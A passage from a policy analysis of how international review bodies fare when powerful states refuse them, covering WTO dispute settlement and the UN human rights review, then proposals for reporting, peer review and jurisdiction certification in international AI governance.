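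All these studies cover only disputes that governments chose to file. Other researchers have tried to reduce this problem by starting from the foreign trade barriers that the American government lists in its reports, whether or not it litigates over them. They found that taking a barrier to the WTO or GATT was more likely to change the policy than negotiation alone. American officials may still have litigated mainly where they expected to succeed, but this comparison includes barriers they did not litigate. Together, the evidence makes it likely that some rulings open markets, but it does not support a large gain from the average complaint.

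### Who can afford to complain

A poor country may lose more from an illegal barrier than it can recover by litigating. Bown (2005), in *Participation in WTO Dispute Settlement*, studied which of the countries affected by a barrier joined WTO cases between 1995 and 2000. Countries with more exports at stake were more likely to take part, as were those with more legal capacity and more power to retaliate. The last two findings suggest that whether anyone makes a complaint depends on more than its merits.

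Some developing countries, however, are among the most frequent users of the system. Davis and Bermeo (2009), in *Who Files?*, attribute the contrast to the high cost of a first case, for which a government must train lawyers, learn the procedure and set up a way for exporters to report barriers. Later cases require much less of this. Using disputes from 1975 to 2003, they found that a developing country was more likely to file a complaint if it had already been party to a dispute, even as the respondent.

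Suppose a trade barrier costs a country's exporters 1.2 million dollars. Bringing a case costs 500,000 dollars, and a government that has never litigated must also spend a one-time 1 million dollars on preparation. An experienced government gains 700,000 dollars by complaining, while a newcomer loses 300,000. If the newcomer expected three such cases, it would gain 1.1 million dollars in total. A country with few exports may never have enough cases to recover the cost of preparation.

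Experience may also be a proxy for how much a country exports or how well its ministries are run. Countries that export a lot or have well-run ministries will have been in more disputes and will probably file more in future, whatever they learned from the earlier ones. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which gives developing countries low-cost legal help, opened in 2001, too late to make much difference during most of the period studied.

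The WTO's records do not show the cases that countries never bring, but the absence of these cases can do lasting damage. *The Missing Developing Country Cases*, by Bown and Hoekman, warns that poor countries that cannot enforce their rights may become less willing to carry out their own commitments. Bechtel and Sattler are more hopeful, because a poor country that joins another country's case as a third party can share the gains without paying most of the costs. However, a richer country has to start the case first, and Kucik and Pelc's results suggest that if it settles in private, it will keep much of the benefit.

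### After appeals stopped working

The collapse of the Appellate Body in 2019 looks like a natural test of whether binding rulings matter. If governments had settled because they feared a binding ruling, they should have become less willing to compromise once they could block one by appealing. No published study appears to isolate this effect on settlements or trade barriers.

The existing work mostly describes what governments have done. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, catalogues the disputes of 2020 to 2022 in which governments appealed to the empty Appellate Body, used arbitration instead or decided not to appeal. Bown and Mavroidis (2024), in *Things Have Changed*, think the ability to block a ruling must have helped to discourage complaints, of which there were very few in 2022. Governments still file some, and IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* observes that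 panels have continued to follow the Appellate Body's old rulings. That may be one reason complainants still find panels useful, since it keeps the panels' reasoning predictable. A panel's report can also strengthen a government's position in negotiations even if the loser appeals. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States appealed in February 2026 after losing a case about its tax credits.

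The drop in complaints is poor evidence by itself. Complaints had been declining since the late 1990s, and some researchers saw that as a sign of success, because governments that expect to lose may avoid imposing illegal barriers. Fewer complaints could mean fewer breaches or less faith in the remedy. The years after 2019 also brought a pandemic and a tariff war between the two largest economies, either of which could have changed trade policy even if nothing had happened to the judges.

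A better test would count trade barriers, including those that nobody challenged. It could compare barriers before and after 2019 for governments that have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators and for those that have not. If binding rulings restrain governments, illegal barriers should have increased more between countries without a working appeal. Selection would still be a problem, since the governments that agreed to arbitration are probably those that care most about keeping the rules.

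## When powerful states refuse: case histories

The United States disabled the WTO's appeal court by refusing to approve new judges, while remaining a member of the organisation. A powerful government can also stay away from a review, as the United States has done at the UN, or ignore a ruling against it. Some of these refusals have lasted for years, while others ended within months.

### How the Appellate Body lost its judges

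American objections began before Donald Trump took office. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American judge. In 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disliked rulings he had helped to write. Members still filled both seats. From 2017, however, the Trump administration refused to let the selection of any new judge begin. By October 2018 only three judges remained, the minimum needed to hear an appeal. Two of their terms ended on 10 December 2019, and the last judge, Hong Zhao of China, left in November 2020. The Biden administration kept the block.

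Some of the American complaints concern procedure. The judges often exceeded the 90-day limit without asking the parties, and they kept hearing cases after their terms expired. Other members replied that appeals had become far more complicated, that empty seats made the delays worse, and that since 1996 judges had been allowed to finish their cases.

A more serious complaint is that the judges made new law. The usual example is "zeroing", a method American officials used to decide whether a foreign firm was dumping, or selling abroad for less than it charged at home. Suppose a firm charges 100 dollars at home and sells one unit in the United States for 90 and another for 110. On average it is not dumping. With zeroing, officials count the first sale as 10 dollars of dumping and the second as zero, which gives a margin of 5 per cent on sales of 200 dollars. The WTO's agreement on dumping does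 not mention the method, and it tells panels to accept a government's reading of the text if it is one of several permissible readings. The Appellate Body still ruled against zeroing repeatedly, and reversed panels that had allowed it. Its defenders reply that the agreement requires a "fair comparison", which is hard to reconcile with ignoring the higher price. The United States had a reasonable case, since several panels had read the text as it did.

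The United States also objected that the Appellate Body expected panels to follow its earlier rulings, although a ruling formally binds only the parties to the dispute. Many governments valued the resulting consistency because they could predict how a panel would read the rules.

In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that conceded much of the American argument. It would have restated the 90-day limit, stopped judges from taking new cases near the end of their terms and confirmed that rulings were not binding precedents. The United States rejected it, saying members first had to explain why the judges had felt free to ignore rules already in force. That was a fair question, but it meant no change to the text would have been enough.

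### Reform talks without agreement

In June 2022 all the members promised to have a fully working dispute system by 2024, but they missed the deadline. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), a chronology of the talks, reports that members' positions have converged on only one subject, developing countries' access to the system, and that even this has not moved since December 2024. One obstacle was that the United States did not say what it wanted instead, and its July 2023 paper contained no proposals.

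The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 spent a day on reform and ended without a meaningful outcome. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) says dispute settlement was reduced to a "footnote" there. In September, the United States blocked the selection of Appellate Body judges for the hundredth time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

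By 24 November the count had reached 102. Colombia made the proposal that day on behalf of 132 members. According to the WTO's summary of the meeting, the United States cited 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating new rights and obligations, and rejected the idea that the body should work normally while members discussed reform. Colombia answered that the rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise. The rules do require this, but they also require consensus for every appointment, so one member can stop the others from filling a vacancy.

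The autumn talks on dispute settlement were still at an early stage. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), members agreed in September that they needed to relearn the history of the system, and in October the United States objected to the chair summarising what they had said. Negotiators on other WTO reforms hope for a result at the next ministerial conference in 2028, but dispute settlement has its own separate talks. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years. They also think that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appeals rather than strengthen them. (Van den Bossche is a former Appellate Body judge.)

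### An appeal court for the willing

In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil, Canada and others created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It is based on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, which lets governments arbitrate a dispute if both agree. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, including Japan, Mexico, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Adding the EU's 27 member countries brings the total to 61 of the WTO's 166 members. The United States, India, South Korea and Indonesia have not joined.

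Joining the MPIA is only a political commitment. As WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* explains, the two sides must sign a separate agreement in each dispute. The panel then works as usual, but either side can require it to suspend the case up to ten days before its report is due to circulate to all members. Either side then has 20 days to appeal to three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, who have 90 days to decide. Their award binds the parties without a vote of the members, and the WTO's normal rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it. The case therefore never reaches the stage where an appeal to the empty Appellate Body could block it.

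WTO Plurilaterals lists two appeals that arbitrators have decided under the arrangement. In December 2022 they ruled largely for the European Union against Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. In July 2025 they reversed parts of a panel report in the European Union's case about how Chinese courts treat foreign patent owners. China could have stayed out of the arrangement and blocked such a ruling, so its participation shows that a major power will sometimes accept a binding appeal it could avoid.

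There have been only two appeals in about five years, but a working appeals process may also persuade a losing government to accept the panel's ruling, as Costa Rica did after losing to Mexico over avocados. WTO Plurilaterals reports that the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc found that participants imposed fewer trade barriers on one another. This suggests that binding rulings restrain governments, though part of the difference may come from which governments chose to participate.

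The arrangement cannot bind outsiders because arbitration requires the consent of both sides. Türkiye, which is not a participant, agreed to arbitrate one dispute with the European Union about medicines, but it was free to refuse. If a participant wins against the United States, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the empty court. The European Union and Brazil have responded by authorizing themselves to retaliate when an opponent does this. That makes blocking a ruling less attractive, but it also means that no arbitrator has to approve the size of the retaliation.

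When the United Kingdom joined in 2025, the participants accounted for 57.6 per cent of world trade. The arrangement covers much less of it, because both sides of a dispute have to be participants. If countries traded with one another in proportion to their shares of world trade, only about a third of that trade (0.576 × 0.576) would be between two participants, and some of that third is trade inside the European Union.

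### The empty chair at the UN

The UN's Universal Periodic Review needs the reviewed government to attend, though it has no judges for a state to block. The United States took part in the first three rounds. The first Trump administration withdrew from the Human Rights Council in 2018 but still sent a delegation to the review in November 2020.

The second Trump administration announced in August 2025 that the United States would not attend its next review. In a letter that Common Dreams quotes from an Agence France-Presse report, the administration said that the review no longer treated countries equally. It also objected to the "politicization" of human rights at the UN and to bias against Israel. The charge of bias has some basis, since the Council has a permanent agenda item on Israel and on no other country. It is a weaker argument against the periodic review, which puts every country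 through the same steps, although governments treat friendly countries more leniently.

The United States did not attend its review at the UN Human Rights Council on 7 November 2025. The same day, the Council adopted a decision without a vote that called on the United States to resume cooperation and postponed the review to 2026. Rivals used the meeting to criticize the United States, according to an automatic UN transcript. Cuba said that the American government was afraid of the result, and China complained that the decision did not explicitly urge the United States to submit a report.

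On 10 November 2026, the United States missed its UN human rights review for the second time, which no country had done before. The US government said that taking part would have implied support for the Human Rights Council, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) reports that the Council postponed the review until January 2027, but NPR's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026) reports that the UN postponed its decision about how to respond.

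The Council has no good option. It considers that a review cannot go ahead without the country concerned (ABC News, *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human*, 2026). Campaign groups want it to hold the review anyway, but UN insiders told NPR they feared other governments would then stay away too, leaving campaigners with no one to present their evidence to. Yet postponing the review each time lets a government avoid scrutiny indefinitely.

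So far there is little sign that other states are copying the United States. According to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a statement by campaign groups, Nicaragua attended its review session in 2024 but then refused to take part in the adoption of the report, and the Council has postponed the adoption three times. Nicaragua stopped cooperating before the first American absence, so it was not following the American example. The Council must soon decide when to start the next round of reviews, and attendance in that round will be a better test.

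### Why Israel came back

The Council's decision of 2025 followed a precedent from 2013. Israel had cut its ties with the Council in 2012 over an investigation into its West Bank settlements, and it missed its review on 29 January 2013. The Council adopted a consensus decision regretting the absence and moving the review to later that year. According to UPR Info's *HRC President presents report on dialogue with Israel* (2013), the Council's president then exchanged letters with Israel's ambassador and reported in June that Israel intended to continue the dialogue. Israel attended its review on 29 October, where it repeated its complaint of bias but answered questions. It took part again in 2018 and 2023.

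The Council responded in almost the same way to both countries, so its procedure cannot explain why Israel returned and the United States did not. Israel's allies probably made the difference. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, recorded at the time that the American ambassador urged Israel to attend the session it later missed and warned that its absence would harm the whole review. Israel also wanted to join the Council's group of Western countries, which admitted it soon after it returned. The United States has no comparable ally to press it and wants little from the Council.

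### Three rulings against major powers

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ for arming the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction. When it lost that argument, it withdrew from the case, and in 1985 it ended its general consent to be sued. The Court ruled in 1986 that the United States had used force unlawfully, had intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and owed compensation. The United States rejected the judgment and twice vetoed Security Council resolutions calling on it to comply. Later in 1986 Congress gave final approval to $100 million for the rebels.

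Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after voters replaced the Sandinista government with one friendlier to the United States. The United States had stopped mining the harbours before the judgment, and Congress ended military aid to the rebels in 1988, after the Iran-Contra scandal. American conduct therefore moved closer to what the Court required, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the Court.

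China refused from the start to take part in the case that the Philippines brought against it in 2013 under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The arbitrators proceeded without it. In July 2016 they ruled that China had no legal basis to claim historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea, and that it had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. China called the award null and void.

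Three months later, China let the fishermen return to the waters around the shoal. This is weak evidence of compliance, because it followed a visit to Beijing by President Rodrigo Duterte, who had chosen not to press the award. The ruling may still have given the Philippines something to trade away. The improvement did not last, and since 2023 Chinese coastguard ships have used water cannon against Philippine vessels near the shoal. China has not accepted the award, though other governments now cite it when they reject Chinese claims.

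The third ruling came from the Council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The Council has 36 member governments and can decide disputes under the main treaty on air travel. In 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Russia contested the case for two years and then withdrew in June 2024. In May 2025, in its first decision on the merits of a dispute between governments, the Council found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

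Russia denied responsibility and rejected the finding, but in September 2025 it appealed to the ICJ. The treaty allows this appeal, which also helps Russia by suspending the decision until the Court rules. Unlike an appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges, this one can be heard.

### The steel tariffs of 2002

President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many kinds of imported steel in March 2002, for a planned three years. The European Union, Japan, China and five other members complained to the WTO. A panel ruled against the United States in July 2003, and the Appellate Body largely upheld the ruling in November.

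The European Union had prepared to retaliate against Bush's steel tariffs with its own tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including fruit from Florida and textiles from the Carolinas, where Bush needed votes in 2004. The WTO's rules on emergency tariffs let complainants retaliate without the usual wait for compliance, so the European Union planned to start in mid-December. Bush ended the steel tariffs on 4 December 2003, before WTO members had adopted the ruling, and said they had achieved their purpose.

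The threat of retaliation probably decided the timing, but compliance was also easier for other reasons. American car makers and other steel users had lobbied against the tariffs, which raised their costs. Bush could also end the tariffs by himself, whereas repealing the meat labels required a vote of Congress. Even so, the United States had kept an illegal measure for 20 months without facing any penalty.

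China has also complied with rulings that mattered to it. In 2015, it ended its export quotas and duties on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, after losing a WTO case about them.

### Where a procedure depends on its most powerful members

| Case | First response | Later conduct | Likely reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Appellate Body | Blocked appointments | Still blocking them in November 2026 | No change |
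| United States, UN review | Absent in 2025 | Absent again in 2026 | No change |
| Israel, UN review | Absent in January 2013 | Attended in October 2013 and since | Pressure and offers from allies |
| United States, Nicaragua | Rejected the judgment | Aid to the rebels ended; no compensation | American politics and a new government in Nicaragua |
| China, South China Sea | Rejected the award | Fishermen returned in 2016; clashes resumed later | Warmer relations with the Philippines, then worse ones |
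| Russia, MH17 | Rejected the finding | Appealed to the ICJ | An appeal suspends the decision |
| United States, steel | Appealed and lost | Ended the tariffs within a month | Retaliation and costs to American firms |

A powerful state can stop a procedure only where the rules require its cooperation. The WTO needed American consent to appoint judges to its Appellate Body, and the UN review needs an American delegation. The law of the sea tribunal could proceed without China's consent or lawyers because an outside official could appoint the missing arbitrators. It issued a ruling, but no one could make China obey it. Better rules could have kept the Appellate Body operating, but they would not have forced the United States to carry out its decisions.

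Losing a powerful member also affects the others unequally. MPIA participants can still bring binding appeals against one another, so the American block hurts them mainly in disputes with outsiders. The UN review continues for the other members, but its defenders can no longer say that it treats all countries alike, which was one of their main answers to charges of bias.

These cases are a poor guide to ordinary disputes because they are famous largely for the refusals. A government that loses a case about customs forms and quietly changes its regulations attracts little attention. The United States still takes part in much of the WTO's routine work. At the November 2026 meeting where it blocked the appointment of judges for the 102nd time, it also reported its progress in carrying out old rulings, including one from 2001 about duties on Japanese steel. It has complied with part of that ruling,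 and the rest needs action by Congress. Such partial compliance is probably more typical of disputes than the open defiance in the South China Sea case.

These cases also don't show whether states refuse rulings because they are powerful or because the subject is important. Nicaragua, the South China Sea and MH17 all involved armed force or control of territory, while the steel dispute was about money. Small countries refuse rulings on security too. Albania took more than 40 years to settle the damages that the ICJ awarded Britain in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had killed 44 British sailors. Great powers may therefore defy rulings mainly because more of their disputes concern security, and only partly because they are powerful enough to do so.

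## Reporting, peer review and certification for AI

The international arrangements governments have created for AI so far involve reporting and discussion, but none includes a review of whether states keep their commitments.

The most active AI reporting scheme deals with companies. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) records that the group then asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code. The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. A second version,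 launched in May 2026, has different questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use AI (OECD, 2026).

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in Korea had each filed twice. No report came from a Chinese organisation. The French developer Mistral AI had pledged in May to report under the new version, but it was not on the list six months later.

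The OECD publishes organisations' answers in full but does not check whether they are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires OECD staff to confirm only that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It also allows the OECD to delist an organisation whose conduct does not match its report, but does not assign anyone to check for this. Employees and journalists can still compare a company's published answers with its conduct. Governments do not report, so the framework cannot show whether any of them regulates AI well.

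### A treaty with a duty to report

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to ensure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. It must also report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public authorities and private companies.

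A conference of the parties receives the reports and decides what form they take and how to handle them. It can also recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. The convention could therefore lead to a real peer review, but only if the conference writes rules for one. GRECO, the Council of Europe's own review of corruption, is a good model. While the convention was still a draft, a committee of the Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, expected the reports and "peer pressure" to bring progress over time.

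The convention is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe (2026)). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one. If the other four ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, and its first parties would have until April 2029 to report.

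Even then, those reports might contain little about the most dangerous systems. The convention excludes national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it would usually not cover a hazardous model still inside a laboratory.

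### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has a wider membership but requires less of its members. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises research on AI in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither has a mandate to review states' conduct.

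The first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Recurring themes at the meeting included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

The panel could help a future peer review by giving governments a common account of the risks. The United States objects even to this. The Inquirer quotes an American official as saying of the panel that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments may influence.

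### An International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for reviewing states' regulation of AI. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions, approving or rejecting each country's whole system for regulating AI. National regulators would remain responsible for individual companies and models. The plan covers frontier AI, except for systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence.

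To be certified, a country would have to adopt the organisation's standards in law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues do not specify the standards, but they outline a possible version with three kinds of licence.

- A developer would need a licence to train or release a model above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ calculations (FLOP). It would tell the regulator in advance about its data, methods and hardware, and either the company or an outsider would test the model for danger.
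- A company that trains large models would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its past conduct.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too. They would have to account for every chip, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

A certificate would matter because certified countries would ban imports of AI products if any country in the supply chain lacked one. A company in an uncertified country could still build a model, but it could not sell the model, or goods that relied on it, in certified countries. Certified countries could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries, though Trager and colleagues treat these export controls as optional.

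They also suggest certifying only countries that enforce the rules. In most agreements, each government would rather let others punish an offender, because punishment also burdens the government that imposes it. Here, a country that kept buying from uncertified suppliers would lose its own certificate, and with it the right to sell to other certified countries, so enforcement would become the default.

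The rule makes the group harder to leave while it is large, but could make it collapse faster if a big member left. Suppose five certified countries buy 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 billion dollars' worth of AI products a year, uncertified countries buy 35 billion, and the import and export rules together prevent companies from selling to both groups. Companies in one of the small countries can sell 90 billion abroad if their country stays certified and 35 billion if it leaves. If the largest member withdraws, those figures become 50 billion and 75 billion, so the small country leaves too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. They add that the strict version would need more political will at the start than one that merely asks members to restrict trade.

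### What the plan takes from finance, aviation and shipping

Trager and colleagues modelled the organisation on FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. All three examine governments and leave most penalties to others.

| Body | What it examines | What can happen to a country that fails | What the IAIO would take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Laws against illicit finance, and their results | Public listing, after which banks may avoid its clients | Assessment of results as well as laws |
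| ICAO | National oversight of aviation | Other countries may bar its airlines | Audits of the regulator, with standards that other states enforce |
| IMO | How states apply shipping rules | Ports may detain its ships or turn them away | Enforcement through members' own laws |

Aviation is the clearest precedent. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the same standards. A country whose airlines want to operate in the largest markets therefore has a commercial reason to improve its regulator.

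Banks can deal with a country normally until FATF lists it, but under the IAIO a country would be shut out of the certified AI market until it passed its evaluation. No country would have a certificate at the start, and FATF manages at most about nine full evaluations a year, so an organisation working at the same pace would need years to assess the countries that wanted to join. It would have to start with a small group or issue provisional certificates.

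Trager and colleagues offer mixed evidence for these models. They cite the fall in airline accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous rise in passenger numbers. But aircraft also became much safer over that period, and ICAO began its audits only in the 1990s. They also cite rising compliance with FATF's standards, but this mainly reflects the laws countries have adopted rather than how well they enforce them.

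They also rely on a 2022 review of research on treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims, except those on trade and finance. This finding gives limited support to a safety agreement that uses trade bans as a penalty, because that is not a trade agreement. The review also found that enforcement was the only design feature that might improve treaties in other fields, which gives such an agreement more support.

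### Competing designs

Some proposals would have an international body inspect AI developers directly. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI projects, which would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. They expected it to arrive in phases. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules it was likely to set, and individual countries would then impose them. A phased agency can begin work before governments agree on its final powers, but it may never get past the first phase.

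Trager and colleagues see two problems with the nuclear model. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, whose response is slow and political. Also, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA inspects states without nuclear weapons to check their declarations, whereas an AI agency would mainly have to inspect the countries that lead the field.

A narrower design would apply FATF's model only to computing power. Banks have to identify their customers, and in 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for cloud companies whose customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Under an FATF-style body, governments would review whether each country imposes this duty and whether its cloud companies comply. The standard would be short, and reviewers could test compliance by posing as customers, as researchers did with firms that set up anonymous companies.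 But the duty would not cover a developer that owns its data centres unless governments extended it.

Other proposals begin with a treaty that contains few detailed obligations. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on AI, under which governments would agree on general aims and add protocols on particular subjects later. The ozone treaties developed this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained almost no limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. A later protocol to the AI convention could establish peer review. Until protocols set detailed obligations, reviewers would have little to measure, as with the Council of Europe's convention.

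In the most recent proposal, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. Whether it would amount to peer review depends on who carries out the checks and whether governments are examined or only companies. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the idea a better starting point than a group of allies would, but probably makes a demanding text harder to agree.

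### Agreed standards

FATF could write its 40 Recommendations within a year of its founding because governments had already agreed on much of the subject. A 1988 UN convention required states to make laundering drug money a crime. Governments have no comparable agreement on what makes an AI system safe enough to train or release. The Hiroshima code is addressed to organisations rather than governments, and the Council of Europe's convention sets broad principles that two countries could apply very differently.

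Supporters of certification think governments can start without a full agreement. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a very partial consensus among a few major players would be enough to set up the organisation, which would then develop the standards. The longer proposal suggests settling the structure within six months of a summit and leaving the standards until later.

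Peer review seems feasible for rules about institutions. Reviewers could agree fairly easily on whether a country has a licensing law, a regulator with enough staff and a duty to report incidents, but much less easily on whether the regulator was right to license a particular model. The early reviews would therefore mostly cover procedure, as those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) did before it began rating results.

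### What reviewers could see

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips. Only a few companies make them, and the chips run in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Reviewers can therefore check some things more easily than FATF can check for money laundering. Trager and colleagues propose adding a register of who owns AI chips and where they are, and giving regulators the technical means to confirm that a project ran on the hardware its developer declared.

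Regulated conduct is harder to observe after training. Running a model takes far less computing power than creating it, and a thief can copy its weights, the numbers that make it work. Another company can also build a much more capable system on top of an existing model without another large training run. During training, a developer might split one run among several data centres so that each stays below the threshold. Trager and colleagues propose that data centres report frontier training, partly so that regulators could detect such splitting.

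Import bans raise a similar difficulty, because a customs officer can see which airline is landing but not which model helped to design a washing machine. The proposal compares this problem with that of certified timber, which auditors track through every company that handles it because it looks like any other timber. Developers can mark some digital products in a comparable way, but a design or a piece of software may carry no reliable trace of the model that helped produce it. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would need better ways to control software. A ban limited to AI models and services would be much easier to enforce than one on every product that AI had helped to make, but it would put less pressure on uncertified countries.

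### Market leverage

FATF depends on how banks react to its list, and studies disagree about how strongly banks react. The IAIO would not have this weakness, since its members would have to restrict trade by law. For a country that wants to sell AI abroad, losing a certificate could matter far more than being on FATF's grey list.

An import ban would hurt countries that export AI products, while chip controls would put more pressure on countries that only buy them. Neither would have much effect on a country that makes its own chips and has a large home market. The plan would therefore put the most pressure on middle-sized countries that might attract developers with lax rules, and the least on the countries where frontier developers are already based.

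As with FATF, poorer countries would probably bear too much of the cost. Trager and colleagues propose a good partial solution, in which the IAIO would offer to monitor companies for any government that asked, so a small country would not need to create its own expert agency. Its government would still have to impose the penalties. The IAIO or a separate body would also share safe AI technology and help countries gain access to its benefits.

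### Keeping models secret

An inspector of a frontier AI developer might learn training methods worth billions of dollars, whereas little of what a FATF team learns would help a rival country. States are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets, and an AI agency could attract similar spying.

Certifying jurisdictions is meant to prevent this. The national regulator would deal with the developer and act as a "firewall", in Trager and colleagues' word, while international reviewers examined the regulator. The reviewers would therefore know less. Suppose a regulator says it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found nothing alarming. Reviewers who cannot see the test can confirm that the regulator has a testing team and a written procedure, but they cannot judge the quality of the test. The plan borrows FATF's assessment of results, which requires information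 that the firewall would keep from reviewers.

The proposal offers several partial remedies:

- Some tests reveal few secrets, such as whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack.
- The IAIO could copy the way the IAEA handles intelligence, with confidentiality agreements, penalties for leaks and private briefings for its head and a few staff.
- A country could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason for it, though other governments would then have less cause to accept it.
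- Leading countries could run their own reviews of others alongside the IAIO's, as the American aviation regulator does alongside ICAO's.

If a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the compute threshold should fall to a tenth of its old level. The company will not want to explain its method, but a regulator that knows how much computing power a model used and how well it scores on standard tests can estimate the gain in efficiency without learning the method. Trager and colleagues conclude that such procedures would reduce the problem of secrecy but not fully solve it.

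### The United States and China

The United States and China both belong to FATF and submit to its evaluations, which is one of the strongest arguments for its method. Neither has accepted anything similar for AI. China has not signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and rejects international authority over AI.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers may not agree. They note that the permanent members of the Security Council shared an interest in stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but their interests in regulating AI differ more. To make membership attractive, they suggest reserving seats on the board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They would also consider weighted voting, or founding the organisation without a treaty, as governments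 did with the body that monitors elections in Europe.

If that fails, a smaller group could start alone. Its members would trust one another with more information and could agree sooner, but other countries would be less inclined to regard its standards as legitimate. FATF grew this way, with the G7 founding it in 1989 and China joining in 2007. But eighteen years is a long time in AI, and China could not easily do without the financial system it was joining. A group led by the United States might instead prompt China to certify its own partners, which would leave two markets with different rules and no review between them.

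A group without the United States or China would have some influence through its market. It would not need either country's consent to refuse it certification, just as the law of the sea arbitrators proceeded without China. But the group's members would then have to ban the leading AI products from their own economies, and few governments would do so unless they thought the danger was grave.

### Private developers

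Private companies build most frontier AI, but reviews of governments can still influence them. FATF, ICAO and the IMO all review governments in order to change what banks, airlines and shipowners do. Trager and colleagues regard private development as a reason to begin with civilian AI, because governments have long experience of licensing dangerous civilian industries. Certification would reduce governments' temptation to attract developers with weak rules, because a company that moved to an uncertified country would lose its customers elsewhere.

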